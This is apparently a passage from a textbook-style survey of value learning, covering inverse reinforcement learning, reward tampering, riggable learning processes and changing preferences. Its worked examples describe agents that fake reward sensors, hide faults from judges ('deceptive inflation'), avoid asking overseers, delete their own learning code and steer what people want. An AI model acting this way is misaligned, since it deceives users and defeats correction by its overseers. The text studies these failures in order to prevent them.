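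One exception is a set of comparisons in which the person never makes a mistake. These show which of two histories the person prefers but not how strongly, and a robot needs the strength of the preference to weigh risks. Comparisons with mistakes can show more because, if people are noisily rational, their error rate indicates how close two options are in value. This advantage depends on unlimited data and on errors that follow the assumed formula exactly.

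The ambiguity becomes dangerous when the environment changes. In the earlier example of carrying two cups at once, a safe trip was worth 10 and a breakage −30, so with a breakage on one trip in ten the average was 6. Suppose the robot has inferred only that average from the owner's choices. Rewards of 4 for a safe trip and 24 for a breakage would also average 6. On a wet floor, where half of the trips end in a breakage, the true average falls to −10, but a robot using the second set of rewards would calculate 14 and keep carrying two cups at once.

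Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the reward can depend on an action's outcome, the data may place almost no limit on the learned reward wherever the probabilities of the outcomes have changed.

Watching the owner on the wet floor too solves the problem in this example, because only 10 and −30 give averages of both 6 and −10. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments guarantee this kind of transfer, even if those environments don't completely identify the reward.

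### Errors in the assumed model of the person

So far, the robot has had an exact model of how its owner's wants lead to actions. In practice, its designers have to assume a rule, such as the noisily rational one, and that rule will be somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the rule still let a learner with unlimited data learn an acceptable reward, by two standards. The looser standard requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

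| What the learner assumes | When it still finds the best policies | When it still ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | Only if the assumption is exactly right | Never guaranteed |
| The person is noisily rational | If the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | If only β, the reliability of the person's choices, is wrong |

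With unlimited data and all reward functions to choose from, a wrong β only stretches or shrinks the learned reward. β made a large difference to the robot that saw its owner sweep because that robot had seen one action and had two fixed candidates.

No standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about what actions lead to. If the learner assumes that the owner's discount factor is 0.9 when it is really 0.8, the shaped reward for cups still explains everything the owner does under that assumption. But at 0.8, the dishwasher plan scores 36 − 0.8 × 30 = 12, while leaving the cup in the sink for ever scores 20.

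In 2022, Skalse and Abate thought a slight error in the discount factor would probably do only slight damage. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that the damage is not guaranteed to be slight. If the true factor were 0.89 instead of 0.8, giving the sink a potential of a little over 110 would again make leaving the cup there look best. This matters because estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely.

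Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the observed behaviour. Suppose the owner values sweeping 0.02 more than vacuuming and, with β = 1, sweeps 50.5% of the time. An observer who recorded 49.5% would infer the opposite preference. Their measure of error ignores the scale of the reward, so it counts this as a complete reversal, although the nearly indifferent owner would lose almost nothing from the mistake.

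These are worst-case results. A learner that prefers small rewards would have no reason to pick a potential of 110 when 0 fits equally well. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept that restricting the candidate rewards may avoid some of the failures, provided the true reward stays among them. They also report that Chan and colleagues found experimentally in 2021 that wrong models of people could cause large errors, which shrank as the models improved.

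The model can also be wrong about a person's beliefs. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that, for AI systems, uncertainty about beliefs remains even if an observer knows exactly what the agent wants. In its example, an AI chooses treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Two models of the disease fit every result seen so far, but they imply opposite treatments for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. An observer who has only seen the AI treat patients who don't take the second drug cannot tell which model it uses.

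### People who are not experts

Three papers from 2026 replace the assumption of a near-perfect demonstrator with something more realistic.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as a new user of a film service. The observer sees what the user chooses but not how much the user enjoys it. If the observer knows only that the user's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero over time, it can find the best option by always guessing that it is whatever the user chose last. However, no method is guaranteed to recover how the user rates the other options. For example, someone who settles on thrillers may give up on comedies and westerns before revealing which they dislike more.

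To learn the full ratings, the observer needs to make the stronger assumption that the user chooses in the noisily rational way according to current estimates, and that those estimates approach the truth quickly enough. The observer can then work out the ratings from the long-run frequencies of the user's choices. If β is 1 and the user picks thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and westerns 10%, thrillers rate about 1.25 above comedies, and comedies about 0.69 above westerns.

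Several mediocre demonstrators can sometimes replace one expert. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), each demonstrator comes with a stated limit on how far they fall short of the best possible total reward. If a household member is at most 2 points short, the learner can discard every reward function under which that person would be 5 points short. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the remaining set. If the demonstrators together rule out enough of the wrong candidates, the learner can recover the rewards that make the best policy optimal, even though nobody demonstrated that policy or came close to it. The guarantee requires the stated limits to be true. If a limit is too strict, the learner may discard the right answer, and if it is too generous, the learner discards very little. No demonstrator can rule out a reward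 that is the same everywhere, so the learner needs a further rule to avoid choosing it.

People also don't plan indefinitely far ahead. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, assume that a person has one reward function but looks further ahead in some situations than in others. Their program learns the reward together with several planners that look different distances ahead, then estimates how much each planner contributes in each situation. For 52 people crossing a simulated road, it predicted 64.7% of actions in new episodes, compared with 54.9% for the standard method. For 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. The learned reward was consistent with the one the standard method found, so the improvement seems to have come mainly from modelling planning better.

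### The planner and the reward

All of these methods assume something about how people plan. In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no learner, however clever, can work out both the planning and the reward from behaviour without such an assumption.

A person can be described as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and the *planner* p turns any reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the person's skills, biases and lapses. Even with perfect observation, the robot sees only π. For any policy π and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π.

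Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. Then if (p, R) explains the behaviour, so does (−p, −R). So a competent person who wants R behaves exactly like a person who wants the reverse of R and gets everything wrong. The two descriptions agree in every environment, so varying the environment does not help here, as it did when watching the owner on a wet floor helped with the broken cups.

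Suppose the owner leaves the dishes overnight and washes them, grumbling, in the morning. Here are four explanations that fit perfectly.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest-scoring action | 1 for whatever the owner actually does, 0 for anything else | The owner never makes a mistake |
| Takes the lowest-scoring action | −1 for whatever the owner actually does, 0 for anything else | Everything the owner does is a mistake |
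| Ignores the reward | 0 everywhere | The owner wants nothing |
| Sensible, but puts off dull jobs | High for a clean kitchen | The owner would like some help in the evening |

Scientists often deal with rival explanations by preferring the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argue that this preference makes matters worse:

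1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can compute π by applying the planner to the reward. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than π itself.
2. A programmer could build any of the first three pairs in the table from π with a few extra lines of code. They are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
3. A sensible pair contains more information than π. It has to specify how far each action falls short of what the person wants, which means specifying the size of every bias. Irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, for example, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine.
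4. The preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd pairs.

If the sensible explanation takes 1,000 more bits to write down than an absurd one, and the learner halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, the sensible explanation starts with 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the absurd one's probability. Simplicity also barely separates (p, R) from (−p, −R), since they differ by only two minus signs.

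The first two steps hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The third is a conjecture. Mindermann and Armstrong support it by noting that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, that individuals change their minds about which choices are rational, and that thousands of years of work on human rationality have produced no simple theory. Such a theory would refute the third step, but (−p, −R) would still be about as simple as (p, R).

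### What could break the tie

Mindermann and Armstrong propose building in what they call *normative assumptions*, which are claims about people's desires or rationality that observation alone can't establish. Humans must share many of these assumptions, since they constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree.

Designers can rule out an anti-rational owner with a weak assumption, such as that people usually do better than chance by their own standards, or that a demonstrator falls short by no more than a stated limit. But neither assumption rules out an owner who never makes a mistake, so the designers also need to assume something about which mistakes people make. That choice is partly a value judgement. If someone spends every evening gambling, one designer may call it a preference and another a failure of self-control, and the robot's behaviour will depend on which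 of them wrote the assumption.

Another possible answer is to use evidence other than behaviour. Evidence from inside the brain is more promising than speech, which is itself behaviour. If the owner says "I wish I'd washed up last night", an anti-rational planner trying to say the opposite would produce the same sentence. The theorem assumes that the robot sees only the policy, and two planners that produce the same policy might work by different mechanisms. Brain scans could then provide evidence for one of them, but somebody would still have to decide which brain process counts as wanting.

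Learning people's biases from data can also work, if the data come from tasks with known goals. Suppose the robot watches its owner play chess, where it can safely assume that the owner wants to win. It can measure the owner's mistakes there and allow for similar ones in the kitchen. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the robot has been told the reward in one setting. But the robot has to assume that the owner makes the same kinds of mistake in both places. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) met significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, ask how anyone could check that a machine has learned the right biases without first limiting the kinds of error it may attribute to people.

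The theorem therefore shows that a learner needs some prior assumption about people, but not that the assumption must be elaborate or hard to supply. A language model trained on human writing has probably learned many of the assumptions that people share, and would treat the anti-rational owner as implausible. Its assumptions could still be wrong where people disagree or have never had to form a view.

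### Gaps in the evidence

Even a correct model of the person helps little if the evidence leaves out something that matters. Soares calls the resulting errors *unforeseen inductions* and illustrates them with an old parable about a program trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. Its makers had photographed the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy one. The program did very well on photographs they had held back for testing but failed on new ones, because it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

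The household robot could make a similar mistake. Suppose the owner labels 500 photographs of the living room as tidy or untidy. All the tidy ones were taken after the family had gone to bed, and all the untidy ones have someone in them. "Nobody is in the room" then fits the labels as well as "nothing is on the floor". Another 500 photographs taken in the same way wouldn't help. A robot that learned the wrong rule might try to keep the family out.

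Soares suggests that a safe learner should look for features that never varied in its training data and ask its operators about them, but there are far too many such features. In his example, a machine spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and the programmers lose interest long before it asks whether happy people need to have brains. Soares accepts that a machine with a good model of its operators could probably guess which questions matter to them, but says it would be difficult to design the machine to use that knowledge in exactly the right way.

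Judges can also miss part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses an agent that carries out tasks in a user's terminal, the window where people type commands to a computer. The person scoring the agent sees only a log of the output.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent's attempt to fix a faulty program will succeed 60% of the time. A working program is worth 10 to the user, a broken one with a visible error is worth 0, and a broken one that the user believes is working is worth −5. The agent can attempt the fix and keep either a plain log, which shows an error if the fix fails, or a detailed log, which proves success but adds clutter that lowers the value of a working program by 1. It can also leave the fault alone and suppress the error message.

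A judge who sees a plain log with no errors can't tell a successful fix from a hidden fault. If the judge is 90% confident that the program works, the log scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5. If the judge is 50% confident, it scores 2.5.

| What the agent does | True value | Average score from the trusting judge | Average score from the suspicious judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts the fix, plain log | 6 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
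| Attempts the fix, detailed log | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Hides the error | −5 | 8.5 | 2.5 |

With the trusting judge, training favours hiding the fault, the worst option for the user. *When Your AIs Deceive You* calls this *deceptive inflation*, because the agent's behaviour makes the judge overestimate the result. With the suspicious judge, training favours the detailed log, although the user would be better off with the plain one. The paper calls this *overjustification*. Neither judge is careless or inconsistent, so averaging the scores of more judges who see the same log wouldn't help. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive, since training reinforces whatever scores well.

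The learner's model of the judge could include what the judge can and can't see, so that a clean log counts as weak evidence. But the model would then also have to represent accurately what the judge believes about things outside the log.

### Whether there is a utility function to find

The arguments so far concern whether a machine can find people's utility function, and they assume that people have one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt this. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values when they have to choose, that preferences change with time and context, and that some values cannot be measured on a common scale.

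Suppose the shelf has room for either a grandmother's cracked teapot or a child's clay bowl, and the owner can't say that either deserves the place more. The robot offers to polish the teapot first, which would make it slightly better, but the owner still can't choose. Giving each option a single number can't represent this. The plain teapot and the bowl would need equal numbers, so a polished teapot worth more than the plain one would also have to be worth more than the bowl. A noisily rational learner that forced the owner to choose repeatedly might see an even split and wrongly conclude that the plain teapot and the bowl are equal in utility.

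Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks, in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. They suggest representing preferences with several numbers, or with ranges, so that some options remain unranked. For general-purpose assistants, they propose aligning the machine with standards for its social role rather than with the user's preferences. The people affected would negotiate and agree on those standards. An assistant that followed them might leave the teapot where it is and ask, because a good assistant is expected to check before moving someone else's heirloom.

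This way, the machine wouldn't have to find a complete ranking that may not exist. But it would still have to learn what "a good assistant" means from what people say and do, and its examples could have the same gaps. People also disagree about standards, and negotiation may not settle every disagreement.

De Font-Reaulx is more optimistic about what there is to learn. He grants that people care about far more things than they could ever demonstrate, but argues that their values have a structure from which a machine could infer the rest. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens health and safety, which nearly everyone values.

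In his account, an outcome's value to a person is its value for its own sake plus the value the person believes it adds through its effects on other things they care about. Suppose Miriam thinks a vaccination would cut her risk of flu from 30% to 10%, and having flu is worth −100 to her. The vaccination is then worth 0.2 × 100 = 20, even if she gets nothing else from it. A simple inverse reinforcement learner that observed her at the clinic might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. If she later became immune, it would predict that she would keep coming back, while a machine that had learned her reason would not.

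This is a good answer to the worry that values are too numerous and untidy to predict, and it gives a machine some grounds for judging outcomes that nobody has seen. It is less effective against Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, because the formula adds everything up on a single scale and they deny that all values fit on one. De Font-Reaulx cites evidence from neuroscience that the brain computes expected value in a common currency. But a brain could use a common currency for each choice and still weigh the teapot differently on different days.

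He also leaves open whether a machine should follow what people want or what they would want if they were better informed. Suppose someone smokes only because they wrongly believe that it hardly affects their health. A machine that understood the structure of their values would know that they want a cigarette and that they wouldn't want one if they knew the facts. It would have to give priority to one of these, and it couldn't learn which by observing the smoker for longer.

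## Theory of agents that can influence the evidence about their goal

Evidence about what people want can have gaps even if nothing alters it before it reaches the robot. A robot working in a house also affects the evidence it receives. It chooses which questions to ask and when, it can turn its camera, and it may change its owner's mind. Learning from rewards and learning from a person's behaviour both have this weakness, because the robot's actions help determine what it learns.

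### Dewey's claim

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey argued that a value learner can't deliberately act to make one utility function more probable if its probabilities over utility functions are well behaved.

The example of the loose papers shows why. The robot gives a probability of 0.8 to u₁, under which they are rubbish. An owner would recycle a similar sheet nine times in ten under u₁ and once in ten under u₂, so the robot expects to see this happen with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If it does happen, the probability of u₁ rises to about 0.97, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to about 0.31. The average of the two is

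0.74 × 0.97 + 0.26 × 0.31 ≈ 0.8,

which is where the robot started. Watching the owner may change its mind, but it can't predict in which direction. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge shouldn't change your estimate of whether there is milk inside, although seeing the milk should.

The calculation uses the same probabilities to predict what the owner will do and to interpret it afterwards. Suppose the robot can play its camera an old clip of the owner recycling a sheet, so that it is certain to see the owner recycle. If it still interprets what it sees by the "nine times in ten" rule, it expects its probability for u₁ to rise to 0.97 and binning the papers to then be worth about 8.4. Stacking them is worth 7, and waiting to see what the owner really does is worth about 8.0, so the robot plays the clip and bins the papers. If its rule took account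 of where the clip came from, the robot would learn nothing from the clip and have no reason to play it.

Dewey's claim therefore holds only if the beliefs used to predict evidence agree with the beliefs used to interpret it. They agree automatically if both come from one coherent set of probabilities. They may not agree if the robot learns to predict evidence from experience while its designers hand-write the rule for interpreting it.

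### Inner reward and observed reward

Everitt and Hutter built their 2016 design around this possible disagreement. In their model, the agent takes an action a, which leads to a state s. The principal looks at s and gives it an *inner reward* equal to the state's true utility. The agent sees only an *observed reward* r, which is the result of applying the state's *delusion function* to the inner reward. This function changes nothing if the agent has left its sensors alone, but it turns every inner reward into 1 if the agent has set its reward sensor to report 1.

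The agent has two sets of beliefs:

- B is about what will happen. B(s | a) is the probability that a leads to s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r in s, whether or not the sensors are honest.
- C is about what the principal wants. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function, and C(r | s) is the combined probability of all the functions that give s the value r.

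Their example is a chess program that can bring about either a neutral position or a lost one, and can also make its sensor report any value. Two candidate utility functions both give the neutral position 0. The true one, u₁, gives the lost position −1, while u₂ gives it 1. The program initially assigns them probabilities C(u₁) = 2/3 and C(u₂) = 1/3.

Without further restrictions, the program considers losing on purpose with its sensor fixed at 1. It is certain that it would then observe a reward of 1 in a lost position. Since u₁ gives that position −1, the observation would rule out u₁ and leave u₂ with a probability of 1. The lost position is worth 1 under u₂, so the plan is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0 whatever the sensor reads. The program therefore chooses to lose, and it treats the sensor reading it fixed as evidence that its principal wanted it to lose.

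### The consistency constraint

The remedy is to allow an action only if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. In the lost position, C gives a probability of 2/3 to a reward of −1 and 1/3 to a reward of 1. With the sensor fixed at 1, B gives a probability of 1 to a reward of 1. The two disagree, so the program may not fix its sensor. It may still lose honestly, but that is now worth

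2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3,

which is worse than 0, so it tries not to lose.

The proof that this works in general is short. Suppose the agent considers a permitted action that leads to state s. The probability it expects to give u after seeing the reward is

Σ B(r | s) × C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s), summed over all rewards r.

Everything after B(r | s) is Bayes' rule, and C(r | s, u) is 1 if u gives s the value r and 0 otherwise. For a permitted action B(r | s) equals C(r | s), so they cancel and leave C(u) × Σ C(r | s, u). Since u gives s exactly one value, the sum is 1 and the answer is C(u), the probability the agent started with. The value of an action then reduces to

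V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s), summed over all states s and candidates u.

The formula no longer includes the observed reward, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. The agent still learns, because the reward it actually receives is stronger evidence for some candidates than for others.

Because the constraint doesn't mention sensors, designers don't have to work out which states involve a tampered sensor. They only need to ask the agent for its probabilities. Some tampering still passes the test. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 passes in the neutral position because both candidates predict a 0 there. Everitt and Hutter rely on the assumption that tampering takes deliberate effort, which an agent with nothing to gain is unlikely to make.

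The toy simulation had ten candidate utility functions and 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensor conditions: accurate, inverted, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. The constrained agent first had to infer C from its reward predictions, and two states with a guaranteed accurate sensor were enough for this. Under most settings, the constraint then permitted only states with an accurate sensor. The simulation shows that the method can be carried out when designers have a short, complete list of candidate utility functions, which they wouldn't have for a real household.

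Everitt and Hutter leave open whether the result extends to agents that act many times, how far B and C can differ before the guarantee fails, whether their model captures every kind of wireheading, and which candidate functions to include. The candidate "whatever my sensor reports is good" is a problem because it fits every reward the agent could observe, genuine or corrupted, so no evidence can count against it. Designers would have to leave it out or give it a very low initial probability.

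### When the evidence is a person's actions

Everitt and Hutter expect the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning, because their mathematics hardly changes if r is the principal's action or advice instead of a reward. A robot that can fake this observation can still steer itself towards a utility function that is easier to satisfy, as the robot with the clip did. They think their constraint could be adapted to these cases, but they haven't proved it.

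One approach is to have the robot treat its owner's utility function as fixed before the robot was switched on. The robot's actions then can't change that function, but the robot still needs a rule for interpreting the owner's behaviour, and the rule can be wrong. For example, if a robot assumes that people always mean what they say and threatens its owner into saying "I'm delighted", it will conclude that the owner likes being threatened.

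### Choosing what to learn

An agent can also influence its goal without faking anything. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, points out that it could ask a leading question, ask someone likely to give a convenient answer, or wait until that person is tired. He calls this *motivated value selection* because the agent's current values partly determine its later ones.

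He illustrates it with an agent that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. The agent assigns probability 0.5 to cakes being good, with each cake worth 1, and 0.5 to deaths being good, with each death worth 1. It can ask its programmers which is right before it acts.

If the agent doesn't ask, its best option is to cause three deaths, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it has no idea what the programmers will say, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks. But if it has worked out that they will say "cake", asking would lead to one cake, worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask and causes three deaths. If cakes were the easier option, it would give up some utility to hear the answer.

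The agent goes wrong because it predicts the answer without letting the prediction affect its values. Armstrong rules this out with a condition he calls *conservation of expected ethics*. For every action and every utility function u, the probability the agent expects to assign to u after the action must equal the probability it assigns to u now. An agent that knows the programmers will say "cake" must already value cakes, so it gains nothing by not asking. The consistency constraint ensures a version of this condition.

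The condition isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, and will find out which before it acts. If it doesn't ask which is good, it will make three of the easy thing, for an expected value of 1.5. It knows that if it asks, the programmers will say "the good one is whichever is harder to make", and it could then get only 1. So it doesn't ask, even though asking would leave the probability that cake is the good one at 0.5. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any further fact, such as "cakes are the easy ones". He says it isn't clear how to build an agent that meets this stronger condition, which may also be too strict to be useful.

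### Rigging and influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned these ideas into a general theory. They define a learning process as a rule that gives each reward function R a probability, P(R | h), once the agent has lived through a complete history h. Two properties matter:

- A process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy can't change the reward function it will learn on average. In symbols, Σ P(h | policy) × P(R | h) × R, summed over histories and reward functions, is the same for every policy, and this must remain true from any point in the history.
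- A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on what the environment is like, and the agent's history merely helps it find out which environment it is in. In symbols, P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over possible environments μ.

In one example, a child will adopt the career recommended by whichever parent they ask first. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. This rule can have quite different properties depending on what the child believes about the parents.

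| What the child believes | The learning process | What the child can do |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Only find out the answer |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable, but influenceable | Determine the career by choosing whom to ask if the parents disagree, but not make banking more likely |
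| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | Choose banking by asking the mother |

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still lead to very bad behavior. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. There is still a 50% chance that the goal is a white victory, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program makes the swap.

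An agent with a riggable process may even accept a loss under every possible reward function. If asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 under either career, asking her still yields 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 for asking the father, so the child asks her. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss, and that every riggable process would lead to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

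The researchers also simulated the example on a small grid. The agent starts near its father, with its mother further away, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1. They took the mother's answer as the correct one and compared an ordinary learner with one whose goal was fixed by what the mother would say if asked.

| The parents' answers | What the ordinary learner does | Its true score | The other learner's score |
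|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother to hear what it already knows, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second case, the ordinary learner correctly predicts that either parent would say "doctor". But if it doesn't ask, it values the money at half of 10, so it scores 4.9 by its own calculation. Like Everitt and Hutter's simulation, this example illustrates the theory but doesn't test trained networks.

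The better learner uses a *counterfactual*, a fact about what would have happened under a different course of action. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to maximise the reward function someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write one itself, but if it has to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, writing its own message gives it no information about what that function is.

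This protection reduces designers' flexibility. Any process that people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable, so designers would have to get the whole process right beforehand, including exact definitions of "asking" and "parent". An uninfluenceable process also doesn't guarantee a good goal. An agent that is certain from the start that only smiles matter can't rig its learning, because it has nothing left to learn, but it may still drug people to make them smile.

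### Agents that resist learning

An agent that uses its current values to judge every plan has no reason to seek an easier goal. But it may then refuse to learn at all, just as the agent with the rocks and diamonds went around the user to avoid a correction.

The problem arises even if the agent choosing between cake and death can't predict the programmers' answer. If it asks, it is equally likely to go on to bake one cake, worth 0.5 under its present 50–50 values, or cause three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. When the same agent judged each future by the values it would have by then, asking was worth 2.

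Everitt and Hutter describe the same fault in an agent that updates C(u) after every reward and always acts on the latest version. In effect, its utility function changes slightly at each step. The agent would prefer its later selves to keep its current utility function, so it tries to avoid learning and, in the extreme case, removes its own ability to learn.

Soares gives an example in which the present goal is plainly bad. A half-trained machine gives a high rating to futures full of happy-looking animatronics. It predicts that more training data would lower this rating and lead it to build fewer of them. If it can delete the part of itself that learns from training data, it will therefore rate doing so highly. Programmers could try to lock that part of the code, but Soares doubts that anyone could trust the lock once the machine could understand and modify itself.

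### Making an agent indifferent

Another approach is to let the goal change but make sure that the agent neither gains nor loses by the change. Suppose an agent with utility function u will switch to v when it receives a signal. Armstrong proposes that after the switch its utility should be

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch),

where E stands for the agent's expectation at the moment of the switch.

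Suppose the household robot expects a utility of 40 from continuing to tidy, and its owner switches it to gardening, from which it expects 25. Its utility becomes v − 25 + 40, where v is the utility it actually gets from gardening. This averages 40, the same as without the switch, so the robot has no reason to hide from the owner or to ask for the change. It also gains nothing by preparing the garden beforehand, because that would raise v and the amount subtracted equally. After the switch, the two corrections are constants, so the robot gardens as well as it can.

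Like the indifferent agent in the grid of rocks and diamonds, the robot doesn't prepare for a change it can foresee. It would throw away all the gardening tools today if that made the shed slightly tidier. It also has no particular reason to keep the switching mechanism working, or to include one in any other machine it builds.

In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) apply this and similar methods to a robot at a concert. Half of the people who arrive are old enough to drink. The robot gives out wristbands at the door to show who is an adult. Later it works at the bar, where it gets a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. People look their age only two-thirds of the time. The robot loses 1 each time it asks for identification or is caught in a mistake, but a human checks only 1% of customers. The robot therefore gives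 everyone a wristband, which earns it 0.99 per customer, compared with about 0.5 for judging by looks.

The organisers could instead reward each drink according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification. The answer depends on the customer's age, not on what the robot did at the door. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. Alternatively, the organisers could add a correction like Armstrong's when the robot moves from the door to the bar, to cancel whatever it would gain from extra wristbands. The robot would then give out wristbands based on how old people look, and still serve any teenager who had received one by mistake.

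Designers can apply these methods even to a reward function they don't fully understand. But a robot would expect neither to gain nor to lose by deleting the correction, so its goal gives it no reason to keep the correction. Armstrong and O'Rourke hope that further research will produce agents that actively help people correct them.

### Influence on the person

An agent may be able to get a more convenient goal by changing the principal, as well as through its sensors and questions. Soares observes that a machine that rates outcomes by its model of what its principal wants may give a high rating to making the principal easier to please. Designers can't solve this by forbidding the machine to affect the principal, since every question it asks will affect the principal in some way.

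If an AI can influence what its human wants, the scale of each possible utility function may also determine what it persuades the human to want. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* considers an AI that will maximise whichever utility function its human agrees to. Suppose a robot can achieve 10 for an owner who wants a tidy house and 6 for an owner who wants a beautiful garden. If it can influence its owner, it will encourage a taste for tidiness. If the designers double the scale of the garden function, the robot can achieve 12 with the garden and will encourage gardening instead. The doubling makes no difference to a robot that knows what its owner wants and can't change it.

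Asking people to check a machine's arguments may not help. Soares imagines a very capable machine that searches for moral arguments its operators would accept on reflection. It might find some that are invalid but extremely persuasive. The operators could label each argument as valid or invalid, but they would have to read it first, and they would mislabel a bad argument if it were persuasive enough.

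Everitt and Hutter's constraint doesn't address this kind of influence. Their model assumes a fixed true utility function, and the danger is a false report about it. A person who has come to love gardening because of a robot's encouragement reports that love truthfully.

### Preferences that change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics to such cases. The model contains the state of the world and the person's *cognitive state*, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world.

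In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob objects strongly at first, so the first showing is worth −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further showing at 100. If the system maximises Bob's total satisfaction, judged by his values at each moment, it will convert him once it plans at least three steps ahead, since −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The original Bob would want the system never to show him this material, even if he became a believer, while the converted Bob would always want to see it. No policy is best by both standards, a situation Carroll and colleagues call *normatively ambiguous*.

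Planning fewer steps ahead would save Bob, but it can make other kinds of influence worse. For example, misleading headlines get clicks today but make readers distrust the site later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will use them, while one that plans further ahead may not.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement the AI should maximise.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
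|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any objections the person had along the way |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early views, or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts | That of the person they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people develop better preferences than they would have had anyway, and can still encourage influence |
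| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must leave the natural course of their preferences unchanged | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable, and still allows misleading headlines |
| Privileged reward | That of one version of the person, which the designers choose | Somebody has to decide which version is right |
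| Unambiguous improvement | That of every version the person could become, each of which must like the result at least as much as inaction | May permit only inaction |

The initial-reward objective can go wrong, although it looks safest because the AI gains nothing by changing judgements that no longer count. In the Derek example, his greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy, and once he is one he will hate it. An AI that serves the original Derek pushes him into poetry, which changes his preferences as a side effect, and keeps him there even though the later Derek loses 10 units of reward per step.

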